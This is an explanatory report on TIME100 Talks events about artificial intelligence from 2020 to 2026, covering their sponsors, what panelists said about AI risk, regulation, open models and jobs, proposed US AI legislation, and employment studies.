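# TIME100 Talks and its conversations about artificial intelligence, 2020 to 2026

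## What is TIME100 Talks, and which of its events are about AI?

TIME100 Talks is a series of moderated interviews and panel discussions that the American magazine TIME has run since April 2020. It is named after the TIME100, the magazine's annual list of the 100 people it judges most influential. The series began as online video in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, and by late 2023 it consisted mostly of live panels with a corporate sponsor. Artificial intelligence became a regular subject in October 2023, almost a year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Between then and June 2026, TIME held at least nine Talks wholly or partly about AI.

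### The online years

TIME (2020) announced TIME100 Talks on 22 April 2020, promising weekly live conversations among people from the TIME100 list and experts from other fields. The magazine had held conferences before, including the 2019 TIME100 Summit, but never an online event series. The first edition, "Finding Hope", was broadcast the next day and covered the pandemic. Its speakers included the immunologist Anthony Fauci, Senator Amy Klobuchar and the actor Angelina Jolie. The Rockefeller Foundation sponsored the series, and its president, Rajiv Shah, was one of the speakers.

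The series had no single host. TIME's own journalists did many of the interviews. In May 2020, its senior White House correspondent, Brian Bennett, questioned Jared Kushner, then an adviser to President Trump, about reopening the economy (TIME, 2020). Sometimes one guest interviewed another, as when Jolie interviewed the Ugandan climate activist Vanessa Nakate. TIME's collection of articles from this period is mostly about the pandemic, racial justice, climate and music, and none of the roughly fifty headlines displayed there mentions AI.

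By 23 September 2020, TIME (2020) was claiming more than 100 notable guests and more than 50 million video views. A press release of 16 October (TIME, 2020) gave the same two figures, although a three-day run of new interviews had aired in between. Both figures are TIME's own, and neither release defines a view, so watching a few seconds of a clip on social media may count the same as watching a whole edition.

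That three-day run opened on 23 September 2020, less than six weeks before the US presidential election, with an interview of Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet, the parent company of Google and YouTube. The interviewer was Nancy Gibbs, TIME's editor-at-large and a former editor-in-chief. The article that TIME (2020) published about the conversation, by Alejandro de la Garza, is entirely about misinformation, although the interview looks the most promising for a history of AI. Pichai said that online platforms can help to amplify falsehoods. He said most of the company's effort went into identifying false or low-quality content and keeping it from being recommended and shared, above all on YouTube, where this had been the team's highest priority for three years. More than 30 teams were working on the problem, and Alphabet was consulting the US government and its intelligence agencies.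 Pichai said that content where people disagree about the balance between free speech and harmful speech had been "hard at scale", but that this was no excuse.

YouTube's recommendations come from machine learning, so in one sense Pichai was describing the control of an AI system. De la Garza does not present it that way and reports nothing on AI risk. However, he quotes only the parts of the "wide-ranging" interview that bore on the election, so it is unclear from the article whether Gibbs also raised AI. TIME lists a recording of the full 23 September edition. In an April 2020 interview with Gibbs for the magazine, outside the series, Pichai had named AI safety alongside pandemics and climate change as a problem that people would have to solve together.

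Algorithms got more attention a month later, on 20 October 2020, when Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, hosted an edition called "Engineering a Better World" in partnership with the consumer goods company P&G. The couple chose the theme and the guests, who included two critics of the technology industry: Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and Safiya Noble, a UCLA scholar whose book *Algorithms of Oppression* argues that search engines reinforce racism. According to TIME's account, Noble said that platforms amplify hatred against the groups it targets and that the harm carries over into offline behaviour. Harris blamed the business model. He said that companies compete for users with a "promise of virality", and that virality does not reward what is true. Noble compared the companies to "foxes guarding the henhouse", and neither she nor Harris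 trusted them to police themselves.

This is a discussion of what ranking algorithms do to public life, and its argument about self-regulation has an obvious later counterpart in AI policy, but nobody in the written accounts describes it as a discussion of AI. TIME reported that the couple's own conversation with Edward Felsenthal, its editor-in-chief and chief executive, was about hate, misinformation and mental health. An Associated Press story on KSAT, *Duke and Duchess of Sussex convene session on digital world* (2020), has the same emphasis. So does UCLA's notice, *Professor Safiya U. Noble Takes Part in Time 100 Discussion*, which stresses profit from amplifying hate.

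Two later online editions are titled "The Future of Innovation". TIME lists the recordings only by title, and that title doesn't show that anyone talked about AI. Citi sponsored another edition, "The Future of Work", which TIME describes in a sentence about business leaders, policymakers and lasting change. That description doesn't show that anyone discussed AI either. Before 2023, the written record of the series contains one discussion of algorithms and none that is plainly about AI.

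### From interviews to sponsored panels

The list of dated events on TIME's website picks up in September 2023, with Felsenthal's live interview in New York with the chef Andrew Zimmern about hunger. The first Talk about AI followed a month later. *How Marketing Executives Are Thinking About Integrating AI Into Their Strategies* (Shah, 2023) describes a conversation on 18 October at TIME's New York headquarters, before an audience of marketing executives in town for Advertising Week. Sam Jacobs, by then editor-in-chief, interviewed an executive from Mastercard and another from the consultancy EY. Meta presented the event.

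Most of the later AI panels have a TIME editor or correspondent as moderator and three guests who speak for their company, university or agency. A TIME journalist then writes a short article about the panel that ends by naming the sponsor. TIME (2023) reported such a panel in San Francisco in November 2023. *U.S. Government Needs to 'Get It Right' on Artificial Intelligence* (Popli, 2024) covered one in Washington the following April, just before the White House Correspondents' Dinner. TIME has since taken the series to Davos during the World Economic Forum and to Cannes during the Cannes Lions advertising festival. The executives and officials TIME wants on stage, and the sponsors, are already in each of these places.

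TIME100 Talks already had sponsors in 2020, when Citi, the vodka brand Smirnoff and AT&T backed the September editions. TIME streamed that year's events on its website and kept the recordings there, but the full recordings featured in its collection include no AI panel from 2023 or later. The evidence for those panels is mainly short articles, whose writers chose a few quotations from each speaker. In one article, Javed, a senior editor at TIME, named sixteen people who attended a Davos event in January 2025, including Harris and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but reported no remarks by any of them. She referred readers to TIME's Instagram account for interviews from the sidelines.

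### The AI events and their sponsors

The first row of the table is a dinner that TIME lists on its website under TIME100 Talks, although it was a different type of event. The titles in the last three rows are the headlines of TIME's articles.

| Date | Place | Title | Presenting sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2023 | San Francisco | TIME100 Impact Dinner: Extraordinary Women Shaping the Future of AI | Meta |
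| 18 October 2023 | New York | Unlocking the Potential of AI in Marketing | Meta |
| 30 November 2023 | San Francisco | Bringing AI Everywhere | Intel |
| 26 April 2024 | Washington | Responsible A.I.: Shaping and Safeguarding the Future of Innovation | Booking.com |
| 21 January 2025 | Davos | Innovating for Impact: Pioneering Solutions for a Better World | "PMI" |
| 22 January 2025 | Davos | Go Beyond: The Transformative Power of AI | Cognizant |
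| 20 January 2026 | Davos | Innovation in a Multipolar Era | Philip Morris International |
| Spring 2026 (article listed 4 May) | Not given in TIME's list | *Business Leaders Say Adapting to AI Is Essential to Survival* | Probably "PMI" |
| 23 June 2026 | Cannes | *"Humans Are Still in Charge": Cannes Lions Leaders on Creativity in the AI Age* | Probably Autodesk |
| June 2026 (article listed 24 June) | Cannes | *"Learn, Unlearn, and Relearn": Business Leaders on How AI Is Changing Creative Work* | Probably "PMI" |

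TIME's own list omits the November 2023 panel and both events of January 2025. Adding them gives sixteen Talks from September 2023 to June 2026, nine of which deal with AI. The other seven were about hunger, heart care, science, health, branding and (twice) sport. Some of the nine were only partly about AI. For example, the Davos panel of 21 January 2025 also covered climate finance and the reformulation of a snack food (TIME, 2025).

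The last three rows are marked "probably" because the evidence for the sponsors is that the articles' web addresses contain "pmi" or "autodesk". This is weaker evidence than a printed sponsor line, since an address can include companies other than the sponsor. The address of the January 2026 article includes the three panelists' companies but not the sponsor. Autodesk would at least be a natural sponsor for the event that Javed (2026) describes as a panel of film industry insiders, because it sells software to filmmakers.

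"PMI" is harder to identify, because two organizations use those initials and both do business with TIME. One is the tobacco company Philip Morris International, which Fortune and the company itself both shorten to PMI. The other is the Project Management Institute, a professional body that certifies project managers. The institute bought advertising on TIME's website in 2026, and one of its advertisements now appears in Shah's article about the 2023 marketing event. Meta presented that event, but a hasty reader could mistake the institute for its sponsor.

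PMI's identity is certain only for the January 2026 Davos panel, because TIME's published copy of the article spells out Philip Morris International. For January 2025, TIME printed only "PMI". This is more likely the tobacco company, which presented a panel at the same meeting a year later. A summary of Fast Company's *Leaders weigh in on how AI is changing creativity at their businesses* describes a TIME100 Talks panel at Cannes, on AI and creativity, with a speaker from Philip Morris International. The subject closely matches the June 2026 event, but the summary is undated and may concern an earlier year. It is unclear which PMI was involved in the spring 2026 event, since its theme, how businesses adapt to AI, would suit the Project Management Institute just as well.

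### Telling a Talk from TIME's other events

TIME runs several kinds of live event whose names begin with "TIME100", and most of them have had AI on the program. The most reliable way to tell which kind an event was is to check the last line of TIME's article about it. For a Talk, that line gives "TIME100 Talks", then the title, then the name of the company that presented it. Articles about the TIME100 Summit, the magazine's yearly conference in New York, end instead with a standard paragraph on the conference and its speakers, as in TIME's *Business Leaders Discuss Finding Balance Between the Human and the Technological* (2025). The sponsor's name doesn't distinguish a Talk from the Summit, because the same company can sponsor both. Booking.com presented the Washington Talk of April 2024 and was also among the sponsors that TIME (2024) credited for that year's Summit.

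An Impact Dinner is an invitation-only meal with toasts or a panel. The October 2023 dinner had toasts, and TIME filed its write-up under TIME100 Talks but called the event an Impact Dinner in the closing line. In print, TIME's *Celebrating top women working on artificial intelligence* (2023) covers the dinner first and then the marketing breakfast under a separate heading, "TIME100 Talks". A year later, TIME (2024) called another San Francisco dinner for AI leaders its "inaugural" one, which is true only if the 2023 dinner belongs to a different series of events.

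TIME also gave some other events more than one label. It described the November 2023 event both as a "dinner conversation" and as part of TIME100 Talks, and the event of 22 January 2025 as both a "roundtable" and a Talk. Both count as Talks because of the closing line, which also distinguishes Talks from other events held at almost the same time. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the TIME100 Davos Dinner the evening before the "Innovating for Impact" Talk, and TIME (2025) listed the two separately in print. On 20 January 2026, TIME held a Talk and an Impact Dinner in Davos, both with panels on AI, and covered the dinner in a separate article. The newest type of event is the TIME100 AI Leadership Forum, a panel of executives in New York that TIME (2026) posted to YouTube that May.

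### TIME's own interests in AI

TIME's owner has a large stake in AI. Marc Benioff, who bought the magazine with his wife Lynne in 2018, is chair and chief executive of Salesforce, a business software company that sells AI products. Javed disclosed the connection in her article on the January 2025 roundtable, whose guests included an executive from Salesforce's AI division. The chief executive of Cognizant, which sponsored the event, and one of his deputies were also guests.

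The magazine also does business directly with AI developers. On 27 June 2024 TIME and OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement that lets OpenAI use TIME's current and archived journalism in its products, with links back to the source. A month later TIME joined the AI search company Perplexity's program for sharing revenue with publishers. Both deals came after the first four events in the table, so they cannot have influenced those, but they were in force for all the events from January 2025 on. By the summer of 2026 TIME was also earning money from AI by serving a version of its articles labeled for software agents, the programs that read web pages on a user's behalf, with sponsored text inserted for the agents to read. The Project Management Institute's block in Shah's article is one of these advertisements.

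Several presenting sponsors also had AI products or services to sell. Meta develops AI models, Intel makes chips that run them, and Cognizant is paid to install AI in other companies. TIME therefore had a commercial reason to treat the adoption of AI as settled, and it also chose the panelists, asked the questions and wrote the articles. None of this proves that a sponsor or an owner picked a speaker or softened a question, and the sponsors Booking.com and Philip Morris International are not in the business of selling AI.

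## What did researchers and officials say there about AI risk and regulation?

Researchers, campaigners and one serving official spoke at four of the events in the table between October 2023 and January 2025. They talked mainly about bias, public trust, competition with China and who gets a say in how AI develops. None of the remarks TIME printed was about human extinction or people losing control of AI.

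### Toasts in San Francisco, October 2023

Jess Sibley, TIME's chief executive, opened the dinner on 12 October 2023 before more than 60 guests at the St. Regis hotel. The dinner had no interviewer, and TIME reported remarks by six speakers.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, said that industry had produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and universities only three. That June she had met President Biden and called for a "moonshot mentality" about investing in public-sector AI. Her figures don't measure research on how models work or fail. Li was encouraged by politicians' interest, saying, "I've never gotten this many phone calls from Washington D.C."

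Sneha Revanur, then 18, wanted young people to take part in decisions about AI, because they will live longest with the results. She said the debate used to be open only to people with credentials such as a doctorate in computer science or years of work in Congress. She had founded the youth group Encode Justice in 2020 in response to California's Proposition 25, a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with an algorithm's assessment of each defendant's risk. Kimberly Bryant, founder of the education nonprofit Black Girls Code, called for people to find and reduce biases in algorithms and to demand transparency from developers. TIME's summary doesn't mention any law or standard that either woman wanted.

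Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that she had grown up in the Soviet Union and was not naturally optimistic, but that stories from users gave her hope. She described a blind colleague who used GPT-4 to get around and a ChatGPT user who had identified her son's rare illness after years of consulting doctors. These anecdotes come from an executive of the company that makes the product, and they don't show how large the risks are. Sarah Conley Odenkirk, an art lawyer, was more cautious. She compared the excitement about AI with the boom and crash in crypto assets, and wanted guardrails to protect creative work made by people.

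### Social media as a warning, November 2023

By the next event, on 30 November 2023, Biden had signed an executive order on AI, but Congress had passed no broad AI law. TIME senior correspondent Alice Park questioned James Landay, a computer science professor and vice director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Raquel Urtasun, who runs the self-driving truck company Waabi; and Cynthia Breazeal, a pioneer of social robotics at MIT.

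According to TIME, Landay said that regulators had left social media companies alone in the hope that they would do the right thing, and that this probably wouldn't be enough for AI. He said some people would still do wrong to make more money, and government would then have to step in. He also wanted developers to change how they design products by studying the wider communities that AI affects, as well as its direct users. The bail algorithm that led Revanur to found her group is an example, since the court uses it but the defendant may go to jail.

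Urtasun put more weight on industry. She thought governments would struggle to keep pace, and wanted companies to build in safety from the start and work with universities and regulators. She said safety is non-negotiable in self-driving vehicles, and suggested similarly strict frameworks for other AI. But it is much harder to specify in advance what a safe chatbot must do, because people use chatbots for thousands of purposes, while a self-driving truck has one job and its worst failures are crashes that everybody can recognize.

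Breazeal presented AI as a complement to people, who she said were "right now" far better than any AI system at social and emotional tasks. She also said that AI was changing what it means to be digitally literate, and that everyone should be able to make things with it. Landay predicted that AI would not be good at creativity or understanding people "anytime in the near future".

He gave no date or test for his forecast, but the part about creativity already looks wrong in at least one field, mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The part about whether AI understands people is harder to settle, and the proofs are not evidence about it.

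Landay also predicted that AI would not replace radiologists, but that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, 2026) reports the best test of this so far, a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance.

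The trial supports the idea that radiologists do better with AI than without it, at least in breast screening. However, it compared two ways of reading scans and did not track radiologists' careers. The medical news site ecancer reported that earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in scan-reading workload. If that holds in ordinary practice, hospitals might need fewer radiologists for screening even if all of them use AI. Landay's forecast does not account for this possibility.

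### Trust, bias and China in Washington, April 2024

The panel in Washington on 26 April 2024 was the only one of the four events where TIME quoted a serving federal official. That official was Shalanda Young, then director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. Brian Bennett interviewed her alongside Michael Allen, a consultant who had worked on the National Security Council under George W. Bush, and Van Jones, a CNN host who founded a nonprofit that fights overcrowded prisons and poverty. Popli reports that all three were optimistic that the government would "get it right", and records no disagreement among them.

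Young worried mainly about trust. She said the government had already been slow to respond to the technology boom and was now starting to use AI itself. If it used AI badly, people would have one more reason to distrust it. Jones worried that algorithms that learn from biased data will make biased decisions, and he expected vulnerable communities to suffer most. He added that "the code is starting to write the code", the closest any speaker at these events came to discussing AI that improves itself.

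Allen thought the way to build confidence was to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in every decision AI helps to make, especially in national security. This doesn't fully answer Jones, because an official reviewing an algorithm's recommendation may have no way of knowing that the data behind it were skewed, and may simply approve it. Popli does not report anyone on the panel raising this problem.

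Young saw the rivalry with China as a reason to expect legislation, while Allen saw it as a reason to legislate carefully. Young said hostility to China had helped produce bipartisan support for the CHIPS and Science Act and the National Science Foundation, provided that members of Congress talked about the economy and science as well as the military. Allen said the government had funded atomic research in the nuclear age, but private companies were now doing most of the inventing. He wanted any regulation to keep the United States ahead of its adversaries.

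Bennett also asked how soon Americans could expect more guardrails. Young replied that some members of Congress wanted a new, independent federal agency that could inform lawmakers about AI "without a political lens", in Popli's paraphrase, and help them with legislation. The article does not suggest that the agency would license AI models or punish companies.

### What happened to Young's rules and Biden's order

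Popli's article leaves out the policy that Young was best placed to explain. Four weeks before the panel, Young (2024) issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), a memo telling the heads of all federal departments and agencies how to manage their own use of AI. It was based on two acts of Congress and Biden's executive order.

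The law firm Mintz summarized the guidance's requirements in *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, publish an inventory of its uses of AI and check AI tools properly before buying them. Most importantly, agencies had to identify which uses could affect people's safety or rights, such as a system that helps decide who receives a benefit, and follow a set of minimum practices for them. This was a direct response to the worries that Young and Jones described on stage, but it covered only the government's own AI, so a company selling a chatbot to the public had no new duties under it.

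President Trump revoked Biden's order at the start of his second term, in January 2025. Young's memo initially stayed in effect because the revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the order, as Brookings explains. On 23 January, Trump signed an order requiring OMB to revise the memo. Young's rules lasted about a year before OMB replaced them with M-25-21, which it published on 3 April 2025, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

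The new memo changed less than the politics would suggest. Its stated purpose was to speed up agencies' adoption of AI. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules for slow adoption. But the consultancy ML Strategies (2025) found that the memo kept certain safeguards for civil rights and privacy. In *Emerging Technology*, the Federation of American Scientists also describes similar elements in both memos, with the second giving each agency more discretion.

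The law firm Hunton counts waivers among the main differences, since agencies can exempt "high-impact" uses of AI when they can justify it. But the Federation lists a waiver process among the features of the earlier framework too, so waivers were not new. How often agencies grant them matters more, and comparing the two texts can't show that. The newer memo also has "Public Trust" in its title, so Young's concern remained at least a stated aim after the change of administration.

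### The bills before Congress in December 2026

When Young spoke in April 2024, Congress had not passed any major AI legislation. By early December 2026 it still had no law regulating the most advanced models, but it had several detailed proposals.

Much of the argument in 2026 was about whether federal rules should override state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have blocked state laws for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with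 the developer's size, including independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk.

The bill faced the same obstacle as the others. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Two days earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a Senate vote on their own bill. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework that included a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

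On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singled out three proposals as serious. Each would set up a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the June draft. They differ in who tests the models and how much they demand of developers.

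| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |

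The regulator in these bills would have the power to stop a product, which the advisory agency that Young described apparently lacked. But it would sit in a department whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss, so a White House opposed to regulation could leave that power unused.

The SAFE AI Act also addresses the issue Jones touched on. It would let officials limit how fast a developer's AI gains capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues interpret this as enough to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems would develop their successors without people. Allen discussed keeping a human in the loop mostly as a safeguard for government decisions, whereas the act applies the idea to AI laboratories. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

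The proposed AI safety legislation may not get far. Maloy is its only Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced the outline only on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. Proposals that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help.

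The Trump administration has moved closer to regulation than it seemed in September. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the administration already does. A White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Neither the current practice nor the audit deadline depends on a new act of Congress, so a later president could drop them as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order.

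### Bengio and Harris in Davos, January 2025

The roundtable in Davos on 22 January 2025 had the guests most likely to talk about severe risks. Yoshua Bengio is among the best-known AI researchers to warn about the technology, and Tristan Harris had criticized the technology industry in the 2020 online edition. Landay also attended. The headline in TIME's collection *Davos 2025* (2026) mentions "hopes and fears for AI", but Javed quotes none of the guests and writes only that participants discussed how AI could improve areas such as health care and climate, along with risks to consider as it advances.

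Web searches turn up no clip of Bengio or Harris from the event, and TIME's Davos collection doesn't list one. *World Economic Forum annual meeting 2025*, a page by the sponsor, Cognizant, has clips only of Cognizant executives. Unless a video survives on TIME's Instagram account, there is no public record of what the two men said there. Even an interview from the sidelines might not show what they said at the table.

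The World Economic Forum lists Bengio on a public panel that afternoon about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, and has published a recording, *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?*. That was a separate event with other guests, so the recording doesn't show what he said at TIME's event. TIME quoted him at length from another Davos discussion a year later, on 21 January 2026, but called it a TIME100 Roundtable, so it falls outside the series.

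Every later AI event on TIME's list of Talks, from January to June 2026, has a headline about business leaders or leaders at the Cannes Lions advertising festival. The list omits an undated Talk called "Disrupting for Opportunity", where panelists discussed AI. It is unclear whether the panel included a researcher or public official.

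## What did company executives say there about AI and jobs?

Most executives on the business panels argued that AI makes workers more productive and changes jobs more than it destroys them. Only the Davos panel of January 2026 seems to have discussed at length the people who would lose their jobs. TIME's articles rarely include the data behind a claim.

### Productivity, and little to fear

At the marketing breakfast on 18 October 2023, Cheryl Guerin of Mastercard called generative AI "an absolute multiplier on what we can do", as Shah reported. Janet Balis of the consultancy EY said to ask which tasks in every job would get easier, not whether the job was under threat. She saw poor data as a bigger obstacle for companies, and cited a trade group's survey in which 78% of marketers had trouble with data quality.

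AI can make tasks easier and still reduce the number of jobs. If it lets a copywriter produce an advertisement in half the time, the company can order twice as many advertisements or employ half as many copywriters. The outcome depends on how many more advertisements the company wants once they cost less, which Balis's printed remarks don't address.

Rob Thomas, who runs IBM's software business, was the most optimistic. At Davos on 21 January 2025 he predicted "an incredible decade" for AI and, in TIME's paraphrase, said people had little reason to fear it. He wanted "the right guardrails", but TIME did not report him saying what they were. He also said that what AI does today would have counted as artificial general intelligence 20 years ago.

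On the same panel, Athina Kanioura, PepsiCo's head of strategy, gave the most concrete example of higher productivity. She said AI had helped the company cut its innovation cycles from about two years to as little as eight weeks. PepsiCo had used AI to reformulate Cheetos for American customers, looking for ingredients less likely to break and for better packaging.

Cutting product development from two years to eight weeks is a reduction of about 92%, but Kanioura was describing a change over "the past few decades", so much of it probably came before generative AI existed. Kanioura also said "as little as" eight weeks, which is the best case, not the average. The example shows that one company develops products faster, but it doesn't show how many people the company needs.

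The Wall Street Journal reported in *IBM CEO Says AI Has Replaced Hundreds of Workers but Created New Programming, Sales Jobs* (2025) that IBM had automated the work of a few hundred human resources staff while its total headcount rose. That fits Thomas's optimism about the company as a whole, but it is less reassuring for human resources clerks who can't write software.

Julie Linn Teigland, another EY executive, took up Balis's argument at "Disrupting for Opportunity", a Talk in New York in autumn 2025. According to TIME, she complained of "too much talk about the erasing of jobs" and too little about how jobs change. TIME gave its article on the spring 2026 panel a blunter headline, *Business Leaders Say Adapting to AI Is Essential to Survival*.

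The film industry panel at Cannes on 23 June 2026 discussed in more detail which work AI could take over. In *'Humans Are Still in Charge'*, Javed (2026) quotes the documentary filmmaker Lauren Greenfield as saying that most of a film's costs come from the essential workers on the production. She expected savings in organizing and transcribing footage, "and maybe a first cut", but didn't think AI would change "the human part" of filmmaking. However, junior staff often learn the trade by transcribing and sorting footage.

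The Fast Company summary may describe the other Cannes panel that month, "Learn, Unlearn, and Relearn", since in it Nigel Vaz of the consultancy Publicis Sapient talks about workers' need to "unlearn". In the same summary, Amit Jain, head of the video-generation company Luma AI, says that people will lose their jobs only to other people who use AI. James Landay made the same forecast about radiologists in 2023. The forecast could be correct even if the number of jobs fell. If one editor using AI did the work of three, the other two would lose their jobs to a person who uses AI.

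### Are open models safer?

Thomas also defended IBM's practice of releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. He said in January 2025 that if people around the world can contribute, somebody will notice a bug and somebody else will help fix it. He thought this made the technology safer, and added that it had "a positive commercial aspect" for IBM.

This is the traditional argument for open-source software, where it has a good record. A programmer who finds a mistake in the code can correct the faulty line and send the fix to everyone who uses the program. An AI model is harder to repair. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and nobody can read through them to find the faulty one. Outsiders can discover by testing that a model gives dangerous instructions, but removing that ability usually takes more training, which may not remove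 it completely.

The more serious objection is that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. Seger and colleagues (2023) made this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a model on its own servers can change the model or switch it off. Once the weights are public, the company can publish a better version, but anyone can keep the dangerous one. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with a modest amount of further training.

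Defenders of open models reply that people should measure the added risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) accepts that developers can't withdraw released weights. It asks how much more harm people can do with an open model than with a web search or a closed model, and finds that existing research is mostly too limited to answer. Openness also lets independent researchers study a model's inner workings, which most companies don't allow with their best closed models.

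Thomas's argument is therefore strongest for the modest AI models for businesses that IBM mostly releases, where a missed fault does limited damage and many outsiders can test for errors. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because one malicious user may be enough and a later correction won't reach that person. TIME's article does not mention this objection, so it is unclear whether anyone on the panel raised it with him.

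### Harm in the transition

At Davos on 20 January 2026, Debra Bauler, chief information and digital officer of the chemical company Dow, conceded that there would be "job impacts". She expected the transition to be painful but thought the outcome would be worth it, TIME reported. Dow wanted to turn its staff from "doers of tasks to directors of systems", meaning that employees would supervise software that does the work they do now.

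Nine days later, Dow announced it would cut about 4,500 jobs under a plan that relied on AI and automation. Chemical companies were also in a slump, so it is hard to know how many of those jobs would have survived without AI. The cuts still show a problem with Bauler's account. One director can oversee systems that do the work of many people, so most of the doers can't become directors unless the company grows a great deal.

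Abhijit Dubey, chief executive of the technology services company NTT Data, was gloomier. He spoke of a "paradox of massive abundance" alongside a massive dislocation of labor. But he also said that in any technological transition "you lose one, you generate one-to-two" jobs. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* forecasts a ratio in that range, with 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced ones by 2030. However, the forecast is based largely on a survey of employers, and it includes the effects of aging populations and the shift to clean energy as well as AI.

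Dubey's two claims are compatible if the new jobs go to people other than those who lost the old ones, and in different places. But he also called AI the first technology that will be "non-human driven". If AI is that different from earlier inventions, their record is a poor guide to how many jobs it will create, which weakens his case for optimism about job numbers.

### What the employment data show

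The best evidence of harm so far concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analyzed ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment before and after ChatGPT's release. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

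The 13% figure accounts for shocks that hit a whole company, such as a fall in its sales. The pattern also persisted when the economists left out technology firms, which had hired too many people during the pandemic. This was not an experiment, so something else could still have hurt junior staff in these occupations specifically. But the declines were concentrated where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

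In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average, but the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero. The economists could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

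The Danish result counts against any claim of mass job losses by 2024 and against the large productivity gains that executives described on stage. The American result, which runs into 2025, fits Bauler's view that the pain comes in the transition, but the people affected have barely started work and so have no tasks to be promoted from. Neither study tests Dubey's ratio, because neither counts the new jobs that AI creates elsewhere in the economy. Both also predate the AI agents of 2026, which can complete much longer tasks than the chatbots the Danish workers used.

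### A tax on AI agents

Dubey didn't think companies alone could protect displaced workers. He mentioned universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. He said one idea for funding such measures was to tax AI agents the way governments tax people. He wanted governments to plan now, and said none was "set up to do this".

TIME's article does not explain how the tax would work, but an invented example shows the main choices. Suppose a company employs ten clerks at $50,000 a year each, and the government collects 25% of each salary, or $12,500. The company replaces six clerks with AI that costs $60,000 a year. It saves $300,000 in wages, and the government loses $75,000 in revenue.

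| What the government taxes | Illustrative revenue | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent, at $12,500 | $75,000 for six agents | The company can run the same work as one agent and pay $12,500 |
| Spending on AI, at 25% | $15,000 | Somebody must separate AI from other software, and revenue falls as AI gets cheaper |
| Wages saved, at 25% | $75,000 | A new company that never employed clerks has no savings to declare |
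| Extra profit of $240,000, at 21% | $50,400 | The company may move the profit abroad or pass the savings on to customers |

The proposal in the first row is closest to what Dubey described, but it is also the hardest to define. Agents are running programs that a company can copy, merge or switch off in seconds, so they are harder to count than people, and they have no salary to tax. Taxing profits avoids the need to define an agent, but governments already tax profits, so the debate would be about the rate.

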